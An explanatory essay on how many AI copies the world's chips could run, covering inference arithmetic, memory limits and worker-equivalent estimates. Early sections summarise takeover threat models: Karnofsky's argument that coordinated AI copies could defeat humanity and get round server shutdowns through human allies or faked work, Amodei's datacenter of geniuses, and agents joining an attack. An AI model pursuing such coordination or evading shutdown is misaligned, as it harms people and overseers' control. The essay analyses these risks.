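# How many AI instances could run in parallel: the limits set by computing power

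## Why does it matter how many copies of an AI can run at once?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. Running the copies costs more, because each one uses computer chips, memory and electricity for as long as it runs. The number that can run at once therefore depends on the supply of computing power, or *compute*. That number affects how much labour AI could add to an economy. It also matters for questions of power, because a person or an AI with enough compute might be able to do without other people's help.

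People who seek power have always needed that help. Even a very able ruler needs others to grow the food, staff the offices and carry the weapons, and any of them can refuse. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers can rely only on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government serves them or has a right to rule. He thought this was true even of despots. A Roman emperor could use force against his unarmed subjects, but he had to persuade his own guards. Hume thought fear alone could not keep a tyrant in power, because one man's "bodily force can reach but a small way" and people fear him only if others already obey him.

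Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, gave a modern version of the argument to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview in December 2025. She said that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon takes many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. Money doesn't lift this limit quickly, because people have particular skills and object to certain work, organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond some size, and an economy is slow to produce new workers. Hadshar expects none of this to hold for AI, because an owner with money can buy compute and run more copies. She adds that a shortage of compute might slow the owner down too. Judging how tight that constraint is requires an estimate of how many copies the world's chips could run.

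Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models, has the same worry about governments in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about fully autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

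In these cases a person uses AI in place of other people. An AI with its own aims might also use copies of itself where a human conspirator would need recruits. It would still need chips, and somebody owns those chips, so it may just depend on the chips' owners instead of recruits.

### Two arguments from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. Earlier writers, including Nick Bostrom, had focused on the danger from an AI far more intelligent than any human. Karnofsky assumed only that each AI could do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also assumed that the AIs would coordinate against people, and set aside the question of why they might.

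Training a system like this takes far more computation than running it, according to the forecasting framework Karnofsky borrowed. A developer that had just finished training could therefore use the same compute to run many copies of the system. Karnofsky estimated that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He called this a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

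Karnofsky grants that people could make life harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of them to find a way round this, for example by having human allies rent servers for them or by faking normal work on a company's own machines. The first option still requires human helpers, though far fewer than an army needs. He also doubts that rival AIs in the hands of different companies and governments would keep each other in check. If the AIs are willing to coordinate across those lines, the outcome depends on the total number and resources on each side. His argument depends heavily on that willingness, but the number of copies doesn't show whether several hundred million of them would want the same thing, and Karnofsky left that question for later essays.

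Amodei pictures fewer but much stronger copies. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, a number he says matches the computing clusters companies were projected to have by about 2027. Each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world or other software. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He considers whether it would choose to do so the key question, and he rejects the view that it inevitably would.

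The total work that AI copies can do depends on how much each one does as well as how many there are. If speed turns directly into work, one million instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the thinking of 10 million to 100 million people, and a few million at the upper speed would match Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. Amodei's figures for speed also vary. Elsewhere in the essay, he says AI systems run hundreds of times faster than humans, but in the same sentence he gives the imagined country ten cognitive actions for each human one.

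Copies of current models can already coordinate to some extent. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) describes two cases involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they formed teams and split up the work without being told to. OpenAI then announced in September that 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days to solve a famous mathematical problem. The teamwork has a known origin, because OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. Neither case shows the lasting common purpose against people that Karnofsky stipulated. Large numbers may also help less than they seem to. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra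 agents add more speed than intelligence.

### Models, tokens and chips

The systems in these arguments are mostly language models or descendants of them. A *model* is a very large mathematical function, and its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it computes. *Training* is the long calculation that sets the weights. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, and unlike training, it takes computing power every time anyone uses the model.

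A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Many models write out their reasoning, also in tokens, before they answer or act. A token count is therefore a rough measure of how much thinking a model has done, including the part that the user never reads.

Chips produce tokens by doing arithmetic. One *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and *FLOP/s* is the number of operations per second. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses. Many models use only some of their weights for any given token, and the weights they use are called *active parameters*. Each token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

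Data centres contain chips of several makes and generations. Analysts add them up in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), named after a processor that Nvidia released in 2022. A chip with twice the arithmetic performance of an H100 counts as two H100e. This measure leaves out memory, which can determine how many copies a chip can serve.

### Copies stored, instances running, worker-equivalents

Talk of "millions of copies" can refer to any of these quantities, and they can differ by large factors.

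A stored copy is a file of weights on a disk. Someone could put a model on a million disks without getting any work out of it.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on its own stream of text. Instances can share one set of weights. A group of chips can load the weights once and advance many streams at the same time, keeping a separate record of what each instance has read and written. Running these streams is expensive, even though a company can copy its model's weights as often as it likes. *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how companies have rationed their new always-on agents. Meta launched its free agent, Muse, only in the United States at first because it was "very compute-intensive to run", according to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI kept its Dots agent for subscribers who pay $100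 a month or more.

A *worker-equivalent* is the amount of AI output that matches one person's eight-hour workday, on tasks the AI can do. The idea comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Current systems fail at some tasks however much compute they use, so a million worker-equivalents can't do the jobs of a million employees if those jobs include such tasks.

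How many worker-equivalents one instance supplies depends on its speed and on how wordy the model is. Suppose an instance produces 50 tokens a second around the clock, which makes 4.32 million tokens a day. If the model needs 432,000 tokens to do what a person does in a workday, that single instance is worth ten workers. If it needs 8.64 million, because it reasons at length and makes false starts, the same instance is worth half a worker. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

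*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also for Epoch AI, uses a cruder conversion based on hours. It defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model and counts each agent as about 4.2 full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and a working week has 40. Li and Bye note that this compares only working hours, although agents can work much faster than people and the quality of the work varies. Their employees are a different unit from Epoch AI's earlier digital workers, so the two totals will probably differ even for the same chips.

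Karnofsky assumes each copy can do the work of roughly one human, so his figure of several hundred million counts both instances and workers. Amodei's figure of millions counts only instances.

### The formula behind the estimates

Estimates of worker-equivalents that start from a stock of chips can all take this form:

**W = (S × p × u × 86,400) / (f × T)**

W is the number of worker-equivalents. The top line gives the number of operations the chips perform in a day: the number of chips, times each chip's peak operations per second, times the fraction of that peak reached in practice, times the 86,400 seconds in a day. Dividing by the operations per token gives tokens per day, and dividing again by the tokens needed to produce a human workday's output gives W, the number of workdays of output the chips deliver each day. W already accounts for the chips running 24 hours a day while the human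 works eight.

- *S*, the number of chips on inference, is large when the owner has many chips and keeps few of them back for training and experiments.
- *p*, the peak FLOP/s per chip, is higher on newer chips and when the chip calculates with less precise numbers, which take fewer bits each.
- *u*, the utilization, is low when chips sit idle or spend their time waiting for data from memory, as they often do when a model is writing at the end of a very long text.
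- *f*, the FLOP per token, is about twice the number of active parameters, so it is small for small models and for those that use only a sliver of their weights at a time.
- *T*, the tokens per workday, is large when a model reasons at length or goes down blind alleys, and small when it gets a task right in a few lines.

If S is in H100e, p has to be the peak performance of one H100 at the numerical precision used in the conversion. Otherwise the calculation counts the extra speed of faster chips twice.

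T differs from the other terms because it compares people with AI models, whereas the others describe only machines and models. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first converts a day of human thinking, at a given number of words per minute, into tokens, and assumes that one token of human thought is worth one of the model's. The second takes software tasks with known human completion times, counts the tokens the model used on them, and scales the count up to eight hours of human work. The two methods can give quite different values for the same model, and the right value also depends on the kind of work. For example, a model translates a page with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

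Because the terms multiply and divide, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in W. When a company reveals how many tokens its models process or how many messages its users send, an estimator can skip several terms by working out tokens per day from that traffic, which leaves only T to estimate. But this traffic reflects only the work customers ask for today, and the chips might be able to do more.

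W also doesn't determine how many instances produce the tokens. A thousand slow instances and a hundred that run ten times as fast give the same total, but the hundred can finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, while the thousand can work on more tasks at once. An owner's choice between them is limited by the chips' memory and by how the chips divide their time among instances.

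## How many instances can a given set of chips run?

The same chips can run a few instances quickly or many slowly, so the number depends on how fast each instance has to be. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) gives an example in which 1,000 chips run either 440,000 copies of a model at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. He wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. Judging his numbers requires some knowledge of what the chips do while a model runs.

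### What happens on the chips

To run a model, an operator first copies its weights from disk into the fast memory beside each chip's processor. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes (GB) of this memory and the newer B300 has 288. Nvidia sells both in servers of eight, and the versions for racks of 72 chips are called the GB200 and GB300. Large models need several chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they fill about 800 GB, more than four B200s can hold. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that it doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s.

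When a request arrives, the model reads the prompt in one pass, called *prefill*. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel, and arithmetic speed is the main limit. For each token, prefill also stores some numbers that the model will use later, in what is called the KV cache ("KV" stands for keys and values).

In the next phase, called *decode*, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. At every step the chip must read the weights it needs and the instance's KV cache from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each byte, so the usual limit is *memory bandwidth*, the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver.

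Dean's figures for the H100 show how large this imbalance is. The chip can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory delivers about 3.6 terabytes (TB) per second. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so 1.8 trillion weights reach the processor each second. With one instance running, the chip does two operations per weight, or 3.6 trillion per second, which is less than 0.4% of its peak.

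Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many instances in a *batch*. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every instance in the batch, so ten instances produce almost ten times as many tokens as one in about the same time. If an H100 had to read only the weights, it could serve about 280 instances before arithmetic became the limit. But each instance also has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and adds to the data the chip must read at every step.

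Two formulas capture most of this. Let *M* be the chips' total memory, *B* their total bandwidth, *L* the size of the loaded weights and *K* the size of one instance's KV cache. Then:

**Largest number of instances = (M − L) / K**

**Tokens per second for each of n instances = B / (L + n × K)**

Total output is *n* times the output of each instance. While the caches are small compared with the weights, adding an instance barely slows the others. Once the caches are larger than the weights, adding an instance mostly slows the others down, and total output levels off at *B / K*.

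If a chip's memory is full and every step reads all of it, the chip can take *B / M* steps per second. The B200 and the B300 both have a bandwidth of 8 TB per second, so the B200 can take about 42 steps per second and the B300 about 28. The B300's extra memory lets an operator run more instances, but each will be slower if the operator fills it.

### Long texts and sparse models

The KV cache normally grows in proportion to the text an instance has read and written, so doubling the length halves the number of instances that fit. These lengths have risen sharply because of coding agents, which accumulate a long history of files, commands and results. Quilici and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark by replaying their firm's own sessions with Anthropic's coding agent. When they ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these sessions, the median request had 88,000 input tokens,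 and one in ten had more than 272,000.

Their results also show that 50% more memory can nearly double the cache a server holds. An eight-chip B200 server held about 22 million tokens of cache, while an eight-chip B300 server held about 43 million. The weights take up about 800 GB on both, which leaves 0.7 TB of the B200 server's roughly 1.5 TB for caches, and 1.5 TB of the B300 server's 2.3 TB.

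Dividing that space by the tokens it held gives at most 35 kilobytes of cache per token, which is very compact for a model of this size. Developers now work hard to shrink the cache. In Kimi K3, about three quarters of the layers that look back over earlier text keep a summary of fixed size instead of an entry for every token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* point out that this saves less memory than it seems to, because serving software stores copies of the summary at intervals (every 32,000 tokens in one popular program) so that it can resume a session from an earlier point. Operators can also move caches into a server's ordinary memory or onto disk, which are larger but slower. On the older H200 chip, Quilici and colleagues found that heavy use of ordinary memory made the delays unreasonable as the number of users grew.

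Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 blocks of weights, called *experts*, in each of its sparse layers. Each token passes through six of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, about 3%, which reduces the arithmetic accordingly. It still needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the next token might need any of the experts.

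Batching also works less well for sparse models. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, the model chooses experts again at every layer and for every token, so different instances need different ones. If the choices were random, one instance would use under 2% of a layer's experts at each step, 44 instances would use half, and 256 would use 98%. With 256 instances, the chips would read nearly all the weights at every step, but each expert would serve only four instances on average. A sparse model therefore needs a much bigger batch than a dense one to share each weight among the same number of instances.

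The usual solution is to spread the experts over many chips and pool the instances from all of them. If 16 chips share the work, each holds 24 of the 384 experts per layer and has more room for caches. The chips must then exchange data hundreds of times per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. The links inside a 72-chip rack are 18 times as fast as the network between servers, so a rack can serve more instances than the same number of chips in separate servers.

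### Checking the AI 2027 example

Dean's example uses a chip that he expects the leading AI company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth, and matches 100 H100s in arithmetic speed and 200 in bandwidth. The model has 10 trillion parameters, and Dean treats it as dense, converting any sparse design into the dense model that would take the same computing power to run.

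In the slow setting, every chip holds the whole model. The weights take 5 TB at four bits per parameter. Dean reserves another 1.8 TB for other purposes and calculates that the remaining 11 TB can hold the caches of 440 copies per chip, with an average of 20,000 tokens each. Each step moves all 16 TB of weights and cache. At 720 TB per second, a chip can run 45 steps per second, so 1,000 chips produce about 20 million tokens per second.

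In the fast setting, each group of ten chips shares one set of weights and serves only ten copies. A group has 7,200 TB per second of bandwidth and moves about 5.3 TB per step, so each copy can generate about 1,350 tokens per second. The 1,000 copies together produce 1.35 million tokens per second. Each copy runs 30 times as fast as in the slow setting, but total output is about one-fifteenth as large.

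The arithmetic works if each copy's cache takes 25 GB, but the design Dean describes implies a cache ten times that size. He gives the model 250 layers and a width of 50,000. Without compression, each token therefore adds 50,000 numbers to the cache for its key and 50,000 for its value in every layer. That makes 25 million numbers per token, or 12.5 megabytes at four bits each, and 250 GB for 20,000 tokens. Only 44 copies would then fit on a chip, so 1,000 chips would run 44,000.

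With the larger cache, choosing the fast setting over the slow one would cut total output by about a factor of two instead of 15. The slow setting would still move 16 TB per step and run each copy at 45 tokens per second, but with a tenth of the copies it would produce only 2 million tokens per second in total. The fast setting would move 7.5 TB per step and produce just under 1 million. The gap would be smaller because sharing weights among copies saves little when most of the traffic is cache.

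Compression, which Dean doesn't mention, could easily close the gap. His 25 GB comes to 1.25 megabytes per token, about 35 times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's model is much smaller, but 440 copies per chip still looks achievable for a model designed with a compact cache.

The forecast is also somewhat inconsistent about the precision of the weights. The worked example stores them at four bits, but Dean's table of deployments lists eight. At eight bits, the weights would take 10 TB and leave room for only 240 copies per chip, even if the caches stayed the same size.

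Dean's headline result implies more than twice the total output in the same table. In the summary, the company can run about 1 million copies by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, which he equates with 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, per second. The table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of that year. The totals are about 670 million and 260 million tokens per second. Both versions give this work 6% of the company's compute, which in the table is 10,000 of the projected chips. At the table's rate, those chips could move about 28 GB per token, just enough for a 25 GB cache if many copies share each set of weights. At the summary's rate, they could move only 11 GB. That might be enough, since Dean expects the model to have shrunk to 2 trillion parameters by then, but he doesn't say what happens to its cache, so the table's figures are safer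 to use.

### What operators have measured

The best public evidence from a large commercial service is DeepSeek's account of 24 hours in February 2025, reproduced in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The servers generated 168 billion tokens that day, or 1.94 million per second, which is about 1,070 per second for each of the 1,814 chips. Each instance generated 20 to 22 tokens per second, so about 93,000 instances were generating text at any moment, or 51 per chip. The average cache held 4,989 tokens. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an instance generating text continuously cost about 94 cents a day.

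The writing speed of 14,800 tokens per second must be for a server of eight H800s, although the reproduced text gives it for "each H800". Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the throughput per server, and the totals agree with that reading. At that speed, writing the day's output takes 131 servers. Reading the day's input at the reported 73,700 tokens per second takes another 96, for a total of 227, the number DeepSeek was using. The servers that did the writing ran about 88 instances per chip.

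Outside teams have since matched these speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version of the system that ran on 96 H100s and generated 22,300 tokens per second per server. Its prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, which probably explains part of its lead over DeepSeek. Better software has also helped vLLM, an open-source serving project, which reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for a DeepSeek model, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests.

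Newer chips are much faster. NVIDIA has published per-chip results for the model DeepSeek-R1 from the September 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. When requests could wait, a GB300 processed 5,842 tokens per second and an H200 processed 1,253. When the system had to respond promptly, the figures fell to 2,907 and 556. The benchmark's organisers hadn't verified the H200 results. In a later round, 288 GB300s reached 2.49 million tokens per second without the response limit, or about 8,600 each, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. A rack of NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, has up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack, according to the company's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

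Agents are harder to count because they spend part of their time waiting for other software. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and adds agents until the system misses a speed target. The average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. In the slowest tier, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. Much of that gap may come from tuning, since Nvidia's engineers set up the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system itself and warned that it might have more room to improve. Nvidia gives the speed target as 30 tokens per second for each agent, but Artificial Analysis gives it as 20.

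| Source | Chip | Text per instance | Tokens per second per instance | Instances per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek AI Insights | H800 | 5,000 tokens in cache (mean) | 20–22 | 51 |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 26 | 51 |
| NVIDIA | GB300 | 27,000 tokens in (mean) | 20 or 30 | 57.5 |
| Quilici and colleagues | B300 | 88,000 tokens in (median) | not given | 48 |
| Dean, slow setting | per H100e | 20,000 tokens in cache | 45 | 4.4 |

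The four measured counts are close together partly by chance. The later tests used better chips but also longer texts, and the SemiAnalysis row is only one of several settings it tried. In another setting, the same type of chip handled 128 sessions at 13 tokens per second. Dean's count is far lower mainly because his model takes as much computing power to run as one with 10 trillion active parameters, about 200 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has.

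### What speed costs in practice

Measurements show that raising the speed for each user reduces a chip's total output more sharply than in Dean's example. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, going from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A tenfold gain in speed reduced output by a factor of 30, whereas in Dean's example a 30-fold gain reduces it by a factor of 15.

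One reason is that chips fall far short of their bandwidth limit when they serve only a few users. SemiAnalysis gives the example of GLM-5, an open model that needs about 21 GB of weights per token at four bits. Eight B200s can move 64 TB per second, so they could in theory write about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user, but the best result with ordinary software was 256. Most of the time is spent starting and coordinating thousands of small programs for each token, and this overhead hardly shrinks as bandwidth improves.

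Specially written software called TileRT avoids much of the overhead. It reached 494 tokens per second at eight bits, about a third of the corresponding limit, but it uses eight chips to serve one request at a time. If Dean's fast setting also reached a third of its limit, his 1,350 tokens per second would fall to about 440. Dean says he didn't fully account for delays in communication between chips, though he doubts they would change his results much.

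Using a different kind of chip can also increase speed. The Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, has a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second but only 44 GB of memory. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would need 114 of these wafers just to hold its weights.

With more memory, chips can also lose less total output when they serve each user faster. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 with the GB300, which has more memory but the same bandwidth, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300's total output was 1.2 times the GB200's at 16 tokens per second per user and 2.8 times at 27. According to SemiAnalysis, the weights left so little free memory on the GB200 that it had to read prompts (prefill) in smaller batches, which left the chips that write the answers without enough work.

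Some published throughput figures count the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes. In the comparison of the GB200 and GB300, each request had eight tokens of input for every token of output, so only about a ninth of the reported throughput was new text. The difference is even larger for agents. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives 87,616 tokens per second per chip at 30 tokens per second per user, seemingly 80 times the throughput of DeepSeek's own service, but nearly all of those tokens are probably input that the system had already stored. The median request in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed had more than 200 tokens of input for each token of output, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states that its throughput figure includes stored input. An estimate of how much human work the chips could do divides throughput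 by tokens per workday, so both figures have to count tokens in the same way.

All these measurements come from open models, because the companies with the most capable models rarely publish the models' sizes or how they run them. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same range of total parameters as Anthropic's largest models and use it as a stand-in for them. Stored at four bits each, its weights would take about 1.4 TB. That would leave less than 1 TB for caches on a server with eight B300s, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves 1.5 TB. Unless their caches are more compact, each chip would run fewer instances of models that size than the DeepSeek results suggest.

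## How many human-equivalent workers could today's compute support?

In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million worker-equivalents, compared with 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer. They divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number they equated with one person's workday. They considered it 90% likely that the true number of worker-equivalents was between 400,000 and about 300 million.

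### OpenAI's tokens per day

Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that 44% of this, or 480,000 H100e, was used for inference. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 480,000 of them could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day at their peak. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach only 5–30% of their peak during inference, and that newer chips calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster. It therefore estimated about 10²⁵ operations a day.

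The number of tokens this compute could process depends on the size of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time. Epoch AI guessed that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by these numbers gives between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from ChatGPT's traffic. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that growth rate would have reached about 4 billion by September. At an assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI assumed that the API, which lets other companies' software use the models, added another quarter of that, for a total of about 20 trillion. A mixture of the two approaches had a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed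 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least plausible for a company like OpenAI.

The agreement between the two approaches is weak evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the average length of a message, and halving that length would halve the second result. DeepSeek's service provides a better check. Nineteen trillion tokens a day from 480,000 H100e is about 460 tokens per second per H100e. DeepSeek generated about 1,070 per second on each of its H800s in February 2025, so 460 is believable if GPT-5 is a larger model.

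A bigger problem is that Epoch AI treats all 19 trillion tokens as output. Chips also use computing power to read text, and the calculation from chips counts the tokens they read as well as those they write. At DeepSeek, reading prompts took 96 of the 227 servers. If OpenAI's chips divided their time in the same way, the output would be closer to 11 trillion tokens a day.

### How many tokens make a workday?

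Epoch AI's first conversion uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch puts at about 380 words per minute. Over eight hours that makes about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 tokens per worker gives about 80 million workers.

The other conversion uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI models can complete and how long the same tasks take people. On a software task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so today's compute could support 2.4 to 24 million workers. This estimate treats a day's work as eight separate one-hour tasks. A single eight-hour task could take more tokens, because the model has more to keep track of and may need to correct more mistakes.

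Epoch AI combined the two conversions because it didn't know how many of GPT-5's tokens equal one human token. The median of 7 million workers corresponds to about 2.7 million tokens per workday. Uncertainty about this conversion is the main reason the interval is so wide. The highest value for tokens per workday is 33 times the lowest, compared with six times for both utilization and the size of GPT-5, and less than two times for OpenAI's total stock of chips.

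### A higher estimate, for researchers

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used the same method to estimate how many researchers a developer could add if AI became as good at AI research as human experts. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They took OpenAI's capacity as 10¹³ (10 trillion) tokens a day and a researcher's workday as 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they gave a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that running an expert-level AI would take about as much computing power as running today's models. If the AI reasoned for longer, the number would be lower.

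The 500,000 tokens are the average that models from 2024 wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks also given to human experts. But a model may not produce in eight hours what a researcher does. Over a full run, 500,000 tokens is only about 17 per second, so the figure partly reflects how slowly those models wrote and how long they waited for experiments to finish. A faster model would write more tokens in the same time, so the same compute would count as fewer workers, even if the model got more done.

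The 20 million figure also leaves out everything the models read. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes the RE-Bench paper's averages for an eight-hour run as about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. If the 10 trillion tokens had to cover input too, OpenAI could support only 340,000 researchers. That estimate would be too low, because most of an agent's input is already stored in the KV cache. But reading still takes some computing power, so 20 million is probably too high for models like these.

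The same problem is more extreme with more recent agents. SemiAnalysis has published examples of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 doing analysts' work, such as building financial models and charts. Eight hours' worth of this work cost roughly $7–30. At an average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens, nearly all of them input. With those numbers, the calculation by Chan and colleagues gives between 330,000 and 1.4 million workers.

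Counting only output tokens gives a much higher estimate. SemiAnalysis' coding sessions used more than 200 input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, even the upper figure of 30 million tokens would include fewer than 150,000 output tokens, and OpenAI could support more than 67 million workers, whereas counting all tokens can give under half a million.

### Using more recent figures for chips

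OpenAI has also gained a lot of computing power since Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It converts the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed into chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on rented chips gives 1.64 million.

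About half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and development, which would leave about 870,000 H100e for inference. That is 1.8 times the number in the October estimate. If everything else stayed the same, OpenAI could produce about 34 trillion tokens a day, and the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to 13 million.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at 1.19 million H100e at the same date, and the five largest American developers had about 6.1 million between them. If each used half its chips for inference, the five could support about 45 million workers at the October ratio.

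These figures are already somewhat out of date. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e.

### An estimate from prices

Using prices avoids some of the trouble with counting tokens, because developers charge less for stored input than for newly written text. Milkweed calculated from METR's results that models did 13 hours of human work for about $80, or roughly $6 an hour. Amazon charged about $12 an hour for an H100, so $6 paid for half an hour on the chip. At that rate, a single H100 running all day would do 48 hours of human work, the equivalent of six people working eight-hour days.

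Large customers pay much less than $12 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At $2, the $6 that pays for an hour's worth of human work from a model would buy three hours on the chip, so each H100 would be worth one worker-equivalent instead of six. One is probably too low, because the $6 also has to cover the developer's other costs and any profit, which leaves less for chips.

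By the same method, OpenAI's 870,000 H100e could support between 1.4 and 6 million workers in 2026. This assumes that a day of analysts' work costs $7–30 and an H100e-hour costs $2, so each workday takes between 3.5 and 15 H100e-hours. The estimate combines Anthropic's prices with OpenAI's chips, and any profit margin would push it up, but it doesn't depend on how anyone counts tokens.

Research at OpenAI seems to be far more expensive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the person at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940. The organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every day of human work. If these figures cover the same people and days, an agent-workday cost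 at least $300.

At $2 per H100e-hour, $300 pays for 150 hours of chip time, so OpenAI's inference chips could supply only about 140,000 agent-workdays a day. OpenAI's agents may do much more work in eight hours than a person does, or AI research may need far more computation than building spreadsheets. API prices may also be several times what it costs OpenAI to run its own models. The published figures don't show how much each of these matters.

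| Basis of the estimate | OpenAI's capacity | Needed per workday | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, METR tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 19 trillion tokens a day | about 2.7 million tokens | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 output tokens | 20 million |
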